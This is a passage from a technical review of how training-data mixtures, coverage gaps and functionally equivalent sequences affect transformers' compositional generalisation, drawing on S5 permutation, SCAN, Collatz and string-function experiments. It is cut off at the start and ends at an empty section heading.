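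The second bound is smaller than the first only when k is greater than 4α. For 120 skills and an exponent of 1.5, leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| Skills per question | Uniform: at least | Power law: enough |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14,400 | 1.7 million |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| 8 | 207 million | 1.7 million |

The S5 experiment had four permutations per question, so the theorems would not imply an advantage for the power law there even if permutations behaved like signs. The arithmetic experiment used an exponent of exactly 1.0, which the second theorem excludes. The lower bound holds for any model trained on the hidden signs by gradient descent on squared error, including a transformer, but the upper bound holds only for the learner that multiplies one estimate per skill. Neither theorem covers operations whose order matters, such as composing permutations.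 The theorems show how an uneven mixture can make learning much easier in principle, but the measurements support the explanation of the S5 result more than the proofs do.

Uniform data contains the necessary information despite the lower bound; the difficulty comes from training on it with gradient descent. Writing each sign as a 0 or 1 turns every training example into a linear equation, and an ordinary equation solver could find 120 signs from a few hundred uniform examples.

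### Exponent, order and granularity

Further S5 experiments show how much unevenness the model needs. In one set, Wang and colleagues varied the exponent and ranked the permutations in lexicographical order (12345, 12354, 12435 and so on). In another, they kept the exponent at 1.5 but divided this list into equal groups. They sampled the groups according to a power law and the permutations within each group uniformly.

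The middle column below gives the chance that two independent draws produce the same permutation, a simple measure of unevenness. This chance equals Σᵢ pᵢ², which sets the initial size of A in the simplified task.

| Training mixture | Chance that two draws match | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.5 | 1.3% | Not learned |
| Exponent 0.75 | 2.5% | Not learned |
| Exponent 1.0 | 5.7% | Learned |
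| Exponent 1.25 | 11.7% | Learned |
| Exponent 1.5 | 20.4% | Learned |
| Exponent 1.5, 40 groups of three | 7.6% | Loss barely changed |
| Exponent 1.5, 60 groups of two | 10.8% | Loss falling, far from zero |

Models trained with larger exponents improved faster at first, but the one trained with exponent 1.5 fell behind at the end because it saw the rare permutations so seldom. The best exponent therefore depends on how long training lasts.

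Grouping also makes the mixture less uneven, but that doesn't seem to explain why the grouped versions learned so slowly. The mixture with 40 groups is more uneven by this measure than the one with exponent 1.0, yet only the mixture with exponent 1.0 learned. This supports the conjecture by Wang and colleagues that fine differences in frequency between individual skills matter in themselves. They call these experiments initial and leave a precise study for later.

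The ranking of the permutations also matters. At exponent 1.5, the model learned slightly faster with lexicographical order than with a random one, and reversed lexicographical order gave similar results. At exponent 1.0, lexicographical order worked but random order apparently did not. A likely reason is that the first 24 permutations all leave the first object in place, and composing any of them gives one of the same 24. The most common permutations therefore make up a complete smaller task with four objects. At exponent 1.0, about a quarter of all training sequences contain only these 24 permutations. The main S5 result used a random ranking, so it does not depend on this advantage.

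Many of the average accuracy curves in the paper's appendix measure accuracy on questions drawn from the power-law training mixture, so they cannot be compared with the scores on uniform questions. For example, the hypothetical model that had mastered 24 permutations scored 68% on the power-law mixture and 0.16% on uniform questions. The separate curves for each frequency group are a better guide to what the model has learned.

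Adding easier examples to the training data can also help. When Wang and colleagues added sequences of one, two and three permutations, the model eventually learned to compose four under uniform sampling, though progress stalled for long periods. Sampling from a power law instead, with the shorter sequences still included, shortened the stalls. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) similarly finds that language models develop long reasoning sooner when training moves from easy to hard than when it mixes all difficulty levels evenly.

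### Why mismatched proportions help even unrelated topics

In S5, learning one skill helps with the others. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) shows that a mismatch between training and test data can help even when the parts of a test have nothing in common. In its example, a student has 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The student's error rate on each topic is 1 divided by the hours spent on it.

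| Hours on European / Chinese history | Error on European history | Error on Chinese history | Error on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 75 / 25 | 1.3% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 50 / 50 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

Dividing study time in the same proportions as the exam wastes time because of diminishing returns. After 90 hours of European history, another hour reduces the exam error by about 0.011 percentage points. After ten hours of Chinese history, another hour reduces it by nearly 0.1 points, even though the topic counts for only a tenth of the marks. Under the best division, an extra hour reduces the exam error by the same amount whichever topic it is spent on. More generally, if the error on a topic falls as 1/n^α with n hours of study, the best share of time is proportional to p^(1/(α+1)), where p is the topic's share of the exam. With α = 1 this is the square root of p,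 which gives a ratio of three to one between European and Chinese history.

The gain can be larger for memorising facts. Suppose that facts appear in the test with power-law frequencies of exponent 1.5 and that there are at least as many facts as training examples. Under matched training, the model keeps seeing facts it already knows, and its error falls as N^(−1/3) with N examples. With the best mixture, the error falls as N^(−1/2), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

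Medvedev and colleagues also prove that some mismatch helps for almost every test mixture, provided there are at least three independent components and the error on at least one changes with training. "Almost every" here means that a randomly chosen mixture has zero probability of being an exception.

A uniform test of equally difficult components is one of those exceptions, because the rule p^(1/(α+1)) gives every component the same share of training when all the p are equal. So this theory cannot explain why power-law training helped on uniform tests of arithmetic and S5. The best training mixture is more even than the test in the theory's examples, but it was less even than the test in the power-law study.

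An experiment by Medvedev and colleagues also supports using flatter data. They gave a model with about 50 million parameters chains of 10 to 50 random functions on the digits 0 to 9, and the model wrote out every intermediate result. The frequencies of the functions in the test followed a power law. Training on the test mixture alone took 4.1 billion tokens to reduce the error on chains of ten functions to 6.5%. When single applications of uniformly chosen functions made up 30% of the training data, 1.7 billion tokens were enough. The added examples were also much shorter, so the flatter frequencies may not explain all of the improvement.

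The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A step-by-step model gets feedback on each function separately, so it can learn a rare function without first knowing the others, and the main risk is that it sees the function too rarely. A direct model gets feedback only on the final product and must learn some skills before it can learn the rest. The school mathematics problems do not fit this account perfectly, because power-law data helped even though the training solutions include intermediate results. But a single step in those problems combines two numbers, often with a remainder after division by 211, so it may itself be a small composition task.

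### A limit on all efficient learners

These results leave open whether an uneven mixture helps only by compensating for a poor learning method. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves that for some Boolean functions, even a better algorithm would not do best on training data that matches the test. A Boolean function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns a single 0 or 1. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

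The construction starts with a family of functions, each determined by a secret key of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it the function's outputs look random to every efficient algorithm. Pérez-Guijarro then changes the outputs for n particular inputs so that each gives one bit of the key.

Suppose that n is 100 and the test draws inputs uniformly. Training on the same distribution is hopeless, because the chance of drawing one of the 100 special inputs is 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸. If the training set were drawn only from the special inputs, the learner would see all of them after about 520 draws on average. It could then read off the key and answer every test question.

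This is an extreme support shift, since the useful training data covers only 100 of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, whereas the S5 experiment changed only frequencies. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The result also applies only to efficient learners, because with unlimited computing time a modest number of uniform examples would be enough. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* argues more generally that a well-chosen training distribution can make learning easier.

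### Where uneven or rebalanced data hurt

Uneven data can also prevent generalisation. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) studied SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In the version they used, "jump" appears in the training data only once, on its own, and the test uses it in longer commands. Standard networks score close to zero. When Patel and colleagues added many made-up verbs to the training data without enlarging it, scores on the same test became nearly perfect.

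They then varied how many longer commands each verb appeared in. Models generalised well even with fairly few verbs when the number of commands grew linearly from one verb to the next, or quadratically (1, 4, 9 and so on). The models generalised poorly when the skew was extreme, where 10% of the verbs had 500 commands each, 30% had ten and 60% had one. For 100 verbs, this makes 5,360 commands, and ten verbs account for 93% of them.

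The most important difference from S5 is probably the absolute number of examples. The rarest permutation in S5 still appeared in 64,000 sequences, while most verbs in the skewed SCAN data appeared in only one command besides their definition. Patel and colleagues conclude that adding a verb helps only if it comes with several such commands. If a small data set follows a power law, the rare skills could easily have too few examples.

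The Collatz study gives a different kind of warning. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, a model receives an odd number n and must apply (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the first loop runs three times and the second once. Half of all odd numbers need one round of the first loop, a quarter need two, and so on. The experiment made long first loops more common in training, with lengths from 1 to 16 either equally likely or with probabilities proportional to 1/length. The test kept the natural frequencies. Accuracy depended on the base in which the model read and wrote numbers:

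| Base | Natural training mixture | Proportional to 1/length | All lengths equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 54 | 90.3% | 97.3% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 87.2% | 49.3% |
| 33 | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Accuracy fell to almost zero in all the odd bases. In most even bases it stayed about the same or fell, though in a few, such as 54, it improved with the milder change. The natural mixture is very uneven, so these results are evidence against flattening the data, not against uneven data. They are consistent with the idea that common, easy cases help a model start learning the task. In the natural mixture, a quarter of the inputs run each loop only once, and models learned those first. But such inputs still made up about 15% of the training data after the milder change, and the odd-base models failed, so a shortage of easy cases may not be the whole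 explanation.

A more even distribution of answers in the training data helped in Charton's study of greatest common divisors, at least in some number bases. No single mixture of training data is best for every task, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict from a task's description which mixture a network will learn from.

### What a failed training run can establish

The S5 model did not learn to compose four permutations without intermediate steps when trained only on uniform data, but the same network learned the task from a different mixture. A researcher who tried only the uniform data could easily have concluded, wrongly, that small transformers cannot learn the task, because the data covered every permutation equally, matched the test and included more than a million examples of each one.

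A failed training run supports only the claim that this network did not learn the task from this mixture with this training method and budget. Saying that an architecture cannot perform a task requires an argument that no setting of its parameters would work. Wang and colleagues note that a transformer can compose k permutations if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. They also point out that earlier proofs that such tasks are hard to learn without intermediate steps assume uniform training data, or data with a similar symmetry. Those proofs are still correct, but they do not cover a power-law mixture.

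A network that fails to learn a skill from a few training mixtures may still learn it from another, and one success is enough to prove that it can. The power-law result shows that a small transformer can learn the S5 skill when someone chooses the training frequencies well. It does not show whether a model would learn the same skill from data that nobody designed for that purpose.

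## Whether each part was seen in each role

The power-law training data for S5 included every permutation many times in each position. Data that nobody designed may contain every skill and still lack some of its uses. Coverage is the extent to which the training data shows each skill in each position and next to each other skill. Suppose a model must apply two of the functions A, B and C in order. Coverage can fail in at least two ways:

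- Training on AB and AC, testing on BA: all three functions occur in training, but B never comes first and A never comes second.
- Training on AB, BC and CA, testing on BA, CB and AC: every function is equally common in both positions, but no test pair occurs in training.

### Two ways to split a multiplication table

The group S5 contains the 120 permutations of five objects, and its multiplication table gives the product of each of the 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained small transformers on a random 30% of the table (4,320 pairs) and tested them on the other 10,080. Each permutation was a single arbitrary symbol, so the models could not tell from the symbol how the permutation rearranges the five objects.

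A random split gives very good coverage. Every permutation is the left element of 120 pairs, about 36 of which end up in the training set, and the same is true for the right side. A test question is therefore an empty cell in the table of pairs, with about 36 cells filled in along both its row and its column. Filling the gaps is not trivial. Two standard designs each succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, after an average of about 40,000 passes through the training data. Success shows that the network can complete a table from scattered entries, but it is no evidence that the network can use a permutation on a side where that permutation never appeared in training.

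To test that, an experimenter could pick one permutation, g, put all 120 pairs with g on the left into the test set, and train on 30% of the rest. The training data would still contain g about 36 times on the right and about 36 times as an answer. These pairs alone do not determine any product g·x, because they are consistent with any 120 answers to the test pairs. A learner has to assume that g stands for the same permutation wherever it appears, and that (a·b)·x equals a·(b·x), as it does for permutations. If the training data contains a pair with a·b = g, the learner can then find g·x by looking up b·x and multiplying the result by a on the left. About 35 training pairs can be used this way, and each works if b·x and a·(b·x) are both in the training data, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. At least one of them works for about 96% of the test pairs.

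A network that fails this test has not applied what it learned about g on the right to g on the left. It may still be able to compose permutations, and it might learn g on the left from a few examples. A learner that had worked out the whole group would need only one, because only one permutation g satisfies g·x = c for a given x and c. Adding pairs from the missing row to the training data would help show what the network lacked. A network that gets the rest of the row right after a few pairs had lacked only evidence about g in that role, while one that needs dozens was probably learning the row as a separate table.

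### Measuring the gap in coverage

Pruthi and colleagues put numbers on these gaps with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

For sequences of k functions, they compare the test and training data at each position and take the average:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

Here Tⱼ is the function in position j. A second measure, D_pair, is the KL divergence between the test and training distributions of neighbouring pairs, pooled over the whole sequence. Both measures are zero when the distributions match, grow when uses that were rare in training are common in the test, and become infinite if the test contains a use that training lacked. In the example with AB, BC and CA, D_pos is zero and D_pair is infinite.

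To create a controlled shift with six functions, Pruthi and colleagues favour three of them at each position in the training data and the other three in the test data. A bias strength α sets the weights at 1 + 10α for a favoured function and 1 − 0.95α for the others. With α = 0.5, these are 6 and 0.525, so the favoured three make up 18 / 19.575 = 92% of the training data at that position and 8% of the test data. The divergence is 0.92 × log(0.92/0.08) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.92), or about 2.04 with natural logarithms and unrounded shares. Other values of α give:

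| Bias strength α | Favoured three: share of training | Same three: share of test | Divergence at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 2.04 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 5.34 |

These are target frequencies. The actual ones differ somewhat because each sequence must use every function once and no sequence may be in both sets. The favoured group moves along by one function at each position, so all the functions are equally common over a whole sequence of six, and only their positions change. Counting how often each skill occurs in the training data would therefore not reveal the shift.

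Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos grew, both for models that answered directly and for models that worked step by step. Direct models already scored zero on the random substitution tables, so their decline is informative only on other functions, such as sorting letters. Accuracy fell faster on those functions for all models. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this faster decline to shortcuts that arise when different sequences compute the same thing.

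Skewed sampling also reduces variety, which could explain part of the decline. When Pruthi and colleagues drew 360 sequences with repeats allowed, raising α from 0 to 1 cut the number of distinct sequences from 360 to 50. They therefore trained other models on equally few distinct sequences without the skew. On the substitution tables, the loss of variety made almost no difference, so the change of positions caused the decline. On the other functions, the loss of variety explained only part of the decline.

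Putting a part next to unfamiliar neighbours reduced accuracy less than putting it in an unfamiliar position. On the substitution tables, accuracy stayed high as D_pair grew, except at the extreme, where pairs were missing from training. Missing pairs do not always cause failure, though. In sequences of only two functions, every new sequence is a new pair, and step-by-step models still got nearly all of them right.

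A transformer's sensitivity to position also depends on how it represents order. Absolute position encodings add to each symbol a learned vector for its place, while relative encodings use the distance between symbols. Among step-by-step models, those with absolute encodings were more sensitive to changes of position, particularly on the substitution tables. A likely reason is that a separate vector for each place makes it easy for the model to tie a function to the places where it occurred in training. Relative encodings did not remove the sensitivity entirely.

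### Functions tied to one position

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had already studied the extreme case in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. Their sequences had five slots, and each slot could hold one of its own four functions or a function that does nothing, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. If any slot can hold any of the 20 functions or the one that does nothing, there are 21⁵, or about 4.1 million.

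Some models were trained only on sequences with at most one active function. Their training data included every function in its proper slot, but they could not combine functions, even when they worked step by step. After just ten sequences with several active functions were added, the models succeeded on nearly all 3,125 sequences. So a model may need some training examples that combine functions, but it does not need to see every combination.

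Moving functions to other slots was much harder. Models trained only on in-order sequences did not learn to do it in general, and accuracy fell as more functions were out of place. Including 100 out-of-order sequences in the training data helped only somewhat.

Direct models failed on new in-order sequences even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues suggest this is because the network's layers run one after another. Computing F and then G in a single pass requires G to be in a later layer than F, so computing G and then F requires a second copy of F after G. A function learned in one role is therefore not automatically available in another. The direct models did better when one function changed the symbols and the other rearranged them. Training on 250 of 625 combinations was then enough for them to handle all 625, possibly because the two kinds of function act on separate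 features of the input.

### What the training answers settle

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define coverage by which answers a learner can infer from the training data, and not by counting positions. Their main task has two steps, or "hops". A question consists of three symbols. One table turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate symbol, and another table combines that with the third symbol to give the answer. The model is trained only on questions and final answers, for example:

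- 2 5 3 → 8
- 7 1 3 → 8
- 2 5 6 → 4

The fragments "2 5" and "7 1" give the same answer when followed by 3. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can infer that 7 1 6 → 4. The match could be a coincidence, since two different intermediate symbols may lead to the same answer. Chang and colleagues therefore call two fragments functionally equivalent at strength k if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every shared context. A question is covered if it can be reached from a training question by swapping functionally equivalent fragments, one or more times. The coverage principle is that a learner that generalises only by these swaps has no basis for answering uncovered questions.

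They tested this with 50 symbols and random tables. Accuracy on questions that used a table entry missing from training stayed at chance level, 2%, even after 50,000 passes through the data. With 5,000 training examples, every new question that used only table entries seen in training was already covered at k = 1. But in a model trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy improved much later on covered questions with little supporting evidence than on those with more.

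A rough count shows how much data this kind of learning needs. With n symbols there are n² possible fragments, about n for each intermediate symbol. If there are N training examples, each fragment appears with about N/n² different third symbols, so two fragments share about N²/n⁵ of them. When this number is small, the chance that they share k is roughly (N²/n⁵)ᵏ. To connect all n equivalent fragments, each needs about one link to another, so n · (N²/n⁵)ᵏ must be about 1. Solving for N gives

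N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) prove this, up to logarithmic factors, in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the later version of their paper. In experiments they measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as much data. A three-hop task had an exponent of 2.58, or about six times as much data per doubling.

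Larger networks did not reduce the requirement. The two-hop exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Writing out intermediate results did reduce it, lowering the three-hop exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

Even then, one variant of the task remained difficult. It had the same number of symbols, but the second symbol both helped determine the intermediate symbol and entered the second table directly. Two fragments with the same intermediate symbol were therefore interchangeable only if they also had the same second symbol, so each training example supported fewer swaps. A direct model trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available questions still did not generalise fully under the standard training schedule, whereas about 20,000 were enough for the ordinary task. Step-by-step training improved the results but did not fix the problem.

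### Facts taught singly and facts used in chains

A training set can also include a fact many times on its own but never as part of a longer chain of reasoning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They built a state-tracking task with 64 entities and 8 relations, each a random permutation of the entities. This gives 512 facts, each stating which entity a relation leads to from a given entity. The training data included every fact in single-step examples, but the researchers kept a random share out of the worked chains. Every test chain in the main comparison used at least one of these withheld facts.

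Like the chains, the single-step examples listed a starting entity and a full series of relations, but only the first answer counted in training. A withheld fact therefore appeared in training only as a first step, and the model had to transfer it to later steps. Mixing the two kinds of example worked better than using either alone. The chains left out the withheld facts, and the single-step examples gave no practice with second steps.

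The best share of single-step examples generally rose with the length of the chains, which is not obvious, because longer chains might seem to call for more practice at chaining. It generally fell as Huang and colleagues withheld more facts. They derive the same pattern for a simplified network in a large, balanced world. If L is the length of the chains and q is the share of facts withheld, the best weight on single-step examples is approximately

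β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q)

The formula gives 0.50 for two-step chains and 0.58 for four-step chains when half of the facts are withheld, and 0.50 for four-step chains when three-quarters are withheld. It assumes a fixed training time and applies to a much simpler network than a language model, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the exact figures.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, with 32 people, 32 relations and facts such as "Jesse Alexis McCann's trainer is Delaney Emma Chadwick". Mixtures again beat both extremes in every setting the paper shows, and withholding more facts lowered the best accuracy any mixture reached. Models can therefore use a fact in a chain after seeing it only as a single statement, but less reliably than if they had also been trained on it in chains.

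*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, by Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), examines coverage across two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts and the training program rewards those with the right final answer. The tasks combined 24 functions on strings of letters. Kong and colleagues either included all 24 in the worked solutions or left out four, but always used all 24 in reinforcement learning. After both stages, the accuracies were:

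| Test | All functions in worked solutions | Four functions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations of three | 98% | 96% |
| New combinations of two | 67% | 52% |
| New combinations of three | 55% | 36% |

The difference hardly shows on familiar combinations. On new combinations of three functions, the gap was 7 percentage points before reinforcement learning (22% against 15%) and 19 points after it, even though reinforcement learning included the missing functions. Kong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen a useful step only if the model already takes that step in some of its attempts. A model that has never been trained to imitate worked solutions containing a function may seldom use that function correctly, so there are few correct uses to reward.

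Practising functions in isolation did not make up for missing combinations. One model scored 4.8% on new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised its accuracy to 14.8%, while the same number of training steps on three-step problems instead raised it to 42.6%. The three-step problems were also closer in length to the test problems, so practice at combining may not account for all of the advantage. In another experiment, the researchers removed eight functions from reinforcement learning. Putting them back in isolation did little for deeper combinations, but putting them back as parts of combinations largely restored performance.

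### A fault of the model or of the test

Chang and colleagues trace the debate over what such failures mean to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the symbolic structure needed for systematic thought. Gary Marcus identified the main limitation as a lack of variable binding, the ability to put any value into an open place in a rule. Someone who understands "first x, then y" can use any permutation as x, including one they have met only as y. By this standard, a network that cannot do this has learned something narrower than composition, and filling every gap in the training data would raise its score without removing the defect.

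The opposing argument is that a test is unreasonable if the training data doesn't determine the answer. This is clearly right for the random tables used by Chang and colleagues. No learner can work out a missing random entry from the other entries, so 2% is the best possible score on those questions and isn't evidence of a weakness in transformers.

People transfer skills between roles partly by making assumptions, which can be wrong. In the two-hop task, the same symbol can appear in first or third place, but it is looked up in a different table in each, so its behaviour in one place can't be used to predict its behaviour in the other. A person who assumed it could would make mistakes, though the same assumption would be correct in S5. Chang and colleagues accept that learners can go beyond coverage by using general properties of a function or by reusing one operation at several steps, and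 both are possible in S5.

The missing row in the S5 table is therefore a fairer test than a missing random entry. The data does not logically force the answer, but the other 119 permutations all behave consistently on both sides, which is good evidence that g does too. The case against the model would be even stronger if the permutations were written as digits. The string 42315 specifies what the permutation does, so a model that had learned the notation would not need training examples with that string on the left.

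The experiments also show that both the data and the model can contribute to failures. Step-by-step models with relative encodings handled changed positions better than models with absolute encodings trained on the same data, so the network's design contributed to the errors. In the study by Kong and colleagues, adding four functions to the worked solutions raised accuracy on new combinations of three from 36% to 55% without changing the network, so part of that failure came from the data.

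## New combinations that compute something already seen

A test can be too easy because a sequence of steps that never occurred in training may compute the same thing as one that did. Suppose a model has learned to sort the letters of a string and then return the most frequent letter, and a test question reverses the two steps. Sorting does not change how often a letter occurs, and a single letter is already sorted, so both orders give the same answer for every string. The model can pass by applying the steps in the order it learned.

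### Composition equivalence

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of functions composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen set. The degree of shared equivalence between training and test is then

δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences)

If 60 out of 100 test sequences compute something that a training sequence also computes, δ is 0.6, even if no sequence appears in both sets. Equivalents arise in several ways:

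- An identity step returns its input unchanged, so "double, do nothing, add 3" computes the same as "double, add 3".
- Some operations commute. "Add 3, add 5" and "add 5, add 3" both add 8.
- Two programs can compute one function in different ways, as a loop and a recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers do.

Two combinations can also be equivalent on only some inputs. One function in the study, shift, replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and z with a. Shifting and sorting give the same result in either order unless the string contains a z. For example, "zbk" becomes "acl" if it is shifted first and "cla" if it is sorted first. A string of six different random letters contains a z with probability 6/26, so both orders give the same result on 77% of such strings.

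Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of six functions. The uniform set consists of the random substitution tables on which direct models scored zero. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ one-to-one tables for 26 letters and only 720 orders in which to apply six of them, so two orders are very unlikely to compute the same thing, and none did in a comparison on 1,000 random strings. The diverse set contains sort, shift, mode (the most frequent letter), filter (the vowels), concatenate (two strings joined) and union (two strings joined without repeated letters). Many orders of these functions are exactly or partially equivalent.

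For each length from two to six functions, a random 80% of the sequences went into training and the rest into the test. In some runs, identity steps filled every sequence up to seven slots. The direct models' accuracy on the test sequences ranged from zero to near-perfect:

| Functions | Without identity steps | With identity steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitution tables | 0% at every length | Near-perfect |
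| String functions | Substantial, especially for four to six functions | Near-perfect |

Step-by-step models were nearly perfect in all four cases. The direct models had learned their training task, since they got 90–100% right on new strings when the sequence was familiar. But they could not apply known tables in an order that produced a new table.

### Identity steps as padding

Filling spare slots with the identity, a function that does nothing, is a convenient way to make sequences equally long, but it lets several sequences compute the same function. When Ramesh and colleagues allowed the same four functions and the identity in each of five slots, their 3,125 sequences computed only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different functions. For example, a single function can go in any of the five slots, and an ordered pair can occupy them in ten ways.

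In the study by Pruthi and colleagues, six functions and one identity step give 5,040 sequences. These fall into 720 groups of seven, because the identity can go in seven places without changing the result. (An appendix to the paper gives 620 groups, which does not fit its own split into 576 and 144.) With a random 80/20 split, the leak is almost total:

- Equivalents of each test sequence: 6
- Average number of them in training: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8
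- Chance that none is in training: 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.006%

So δ is practically 1, although a check for repeated sequences would find nothing wrong.

To confirm that this explains the high scores, the researchers kept whole groups on one side of the split, then swapped about half the members between some training and test groups. Accuracy rose with the share of groups that appeared on both sides. Models with absolute position encodings stopped improving once about half the groups were shared, mostly because they failed on sequences that began with the identity. These failures reflect a gap in position coverage and show that an equivalent training example helps only if the model can use it.

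Changing the number of real functions removes the leak while keeping the padding. For example, a model might train on sequences of six substitution tables and be tested on sequences of three tables and four identity steps. Leaving out tables changes what a sequence computes, so the test sequences have no equivalents in training. Direct models failed completely on such tests, because their earlier benefit had come from the same functions appearing in both training and test data rather than from the padding.

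Pruthi and colleagues also use padding to explain why Ramesh and colleagues found limited but nonzero accuracy for direct models on substitution tables. This seems doubtful because each slot in that experiment had its own four functions, so moving the identity also changed which functions were available, and the 3,125 sequences should all compute different things. Their other suggestion, that the reported average included sequences from training, fits better.

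### From no shared equivalence to full sharing

The string functions have no ready-made groups, so Pruthi and colleagues built them by running all 720 orders of the six functions on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two sequences if the outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs, and put sequences in one group if a chain of links connected them. This gave 14 groups. The researchers then divided the sequences equally between training and test, at first without splitting any group, and swapped members to increase the sharing:

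| Shared equivalence | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy does not rise in proportion to sharing. If every shared sequence had the same 78% chance of success and all others had none, accuracy at half sharing would be 39%, but it was 10%. Pruthi and colleagues point out that small groups leave few training examples and that some equivalences hold for only part of the inputs, which is also why full sharing does not reach 100%. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters, gave the same upward trend.

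The string experiment does not isolate equivalence perfectly. Sequences in one of the larger groups usually end with union or concatenate followed by shift, while those in another end with union followed by concatenate. Withholding a whole group therefore also withholds its typical endings, which is a coverage shift. The padded substitution tables provide cleaner evidence because moving an identity step does not change the order of the real functions.

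Equivalence also affected the step-by-step models. On the string functions, they sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results but still gave the right final answer. On the substitution tables without identity steps, accuracy was the same whether it was measured on the final answer alone or on every step. Checking only final answers can therefore overstate how often a model follows the procedure it has supposedly learned.

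### How a loose duplicate check inflates the score

The choice of 1% agreement may look excessive, since two programs that differ on 99% of inputs are hardly duplicates. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher thresholds:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with nominally 0% shared | Accuracy with 100% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
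| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

(The 1% row differs by a few points from the previous table, although the settings appear to be the same.)

For example, shift then sort gives the same output as sort then shift on 77% of strings. A check that requires 95% agreement treats the two sequences as unrelated, so it may put one in training and the other in the test. A model that gives the trained sequence's answer will then score 77% on a supposedly new function. Removing all recognised equivalents lowers the score by 66 points with the 1% check but by only seven with the 95% check, so a researcher using the 95% check might conclude that direct models combine functions well.

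A very strict check can group sequences that have little in common, because long chains of weak links can join them. Removing such a group also removes sequences that aren't duplicates, which widens the coverage gap. The 4% score therefore probably somewhat understates performance on functions that are merely new, but partial equivalents certainly contribute to the 84% score.

Researchers who train models to write programs from examples took similar precautions earlier. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) warns that a model could memorise a "successor" function in training and reuse it to pass a test on "increment", because the test accepts any program with the right behaviour. *Learning to Combine Per-Example Solutions for Neural Program Synthesis* (2021) compared each test program with every training program (up to 189,328) and discarded it if it was functionally equivalent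 to any of them.

### Programs written by people

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) is a coding benchmark made from problems on programming websites. In one part, a model has to predict the output of a short program. The 479 items in this part come from only 85 problems, and the programs are correct solutions that people submitted. Solutions to the same problem may use different loops or libraries, but they compute the same function.

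Pruthi and colleagues chose nine of these functions, each with six programs, and fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama 3 8B to predict outputs. They added four of the six programs to the training pool for none, five or all nine of the functions, keeping the total at 100,000 examples. Accuracy on the held-out programs rose substantially when the training data included other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings gave the same pattern, so the model was not just connecting names with outputs.

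Results varied across the nine functions. For distanceTraveled, the model achieved non-trivial accuracy only when the training data included equivalent programs. For minLength, its accuracy improved even without them, perhaps because similar functions with other names remained in the training data.

Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of these gains. They could not control the length, order, coverage or structure of programs that people had written. They also assume that pretraining had not included output prediction, and support this with the model's score before fine-tuning. Training on one solution may also show the model what outputs the function typically produces, which would help with a second solution even if the model never recognised the two as equivalent. The case study makes it plausible that equivalence matters for real code, but the controlled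 experiments are much stronger evidence about how it works.

### New functions without an equivalent in training

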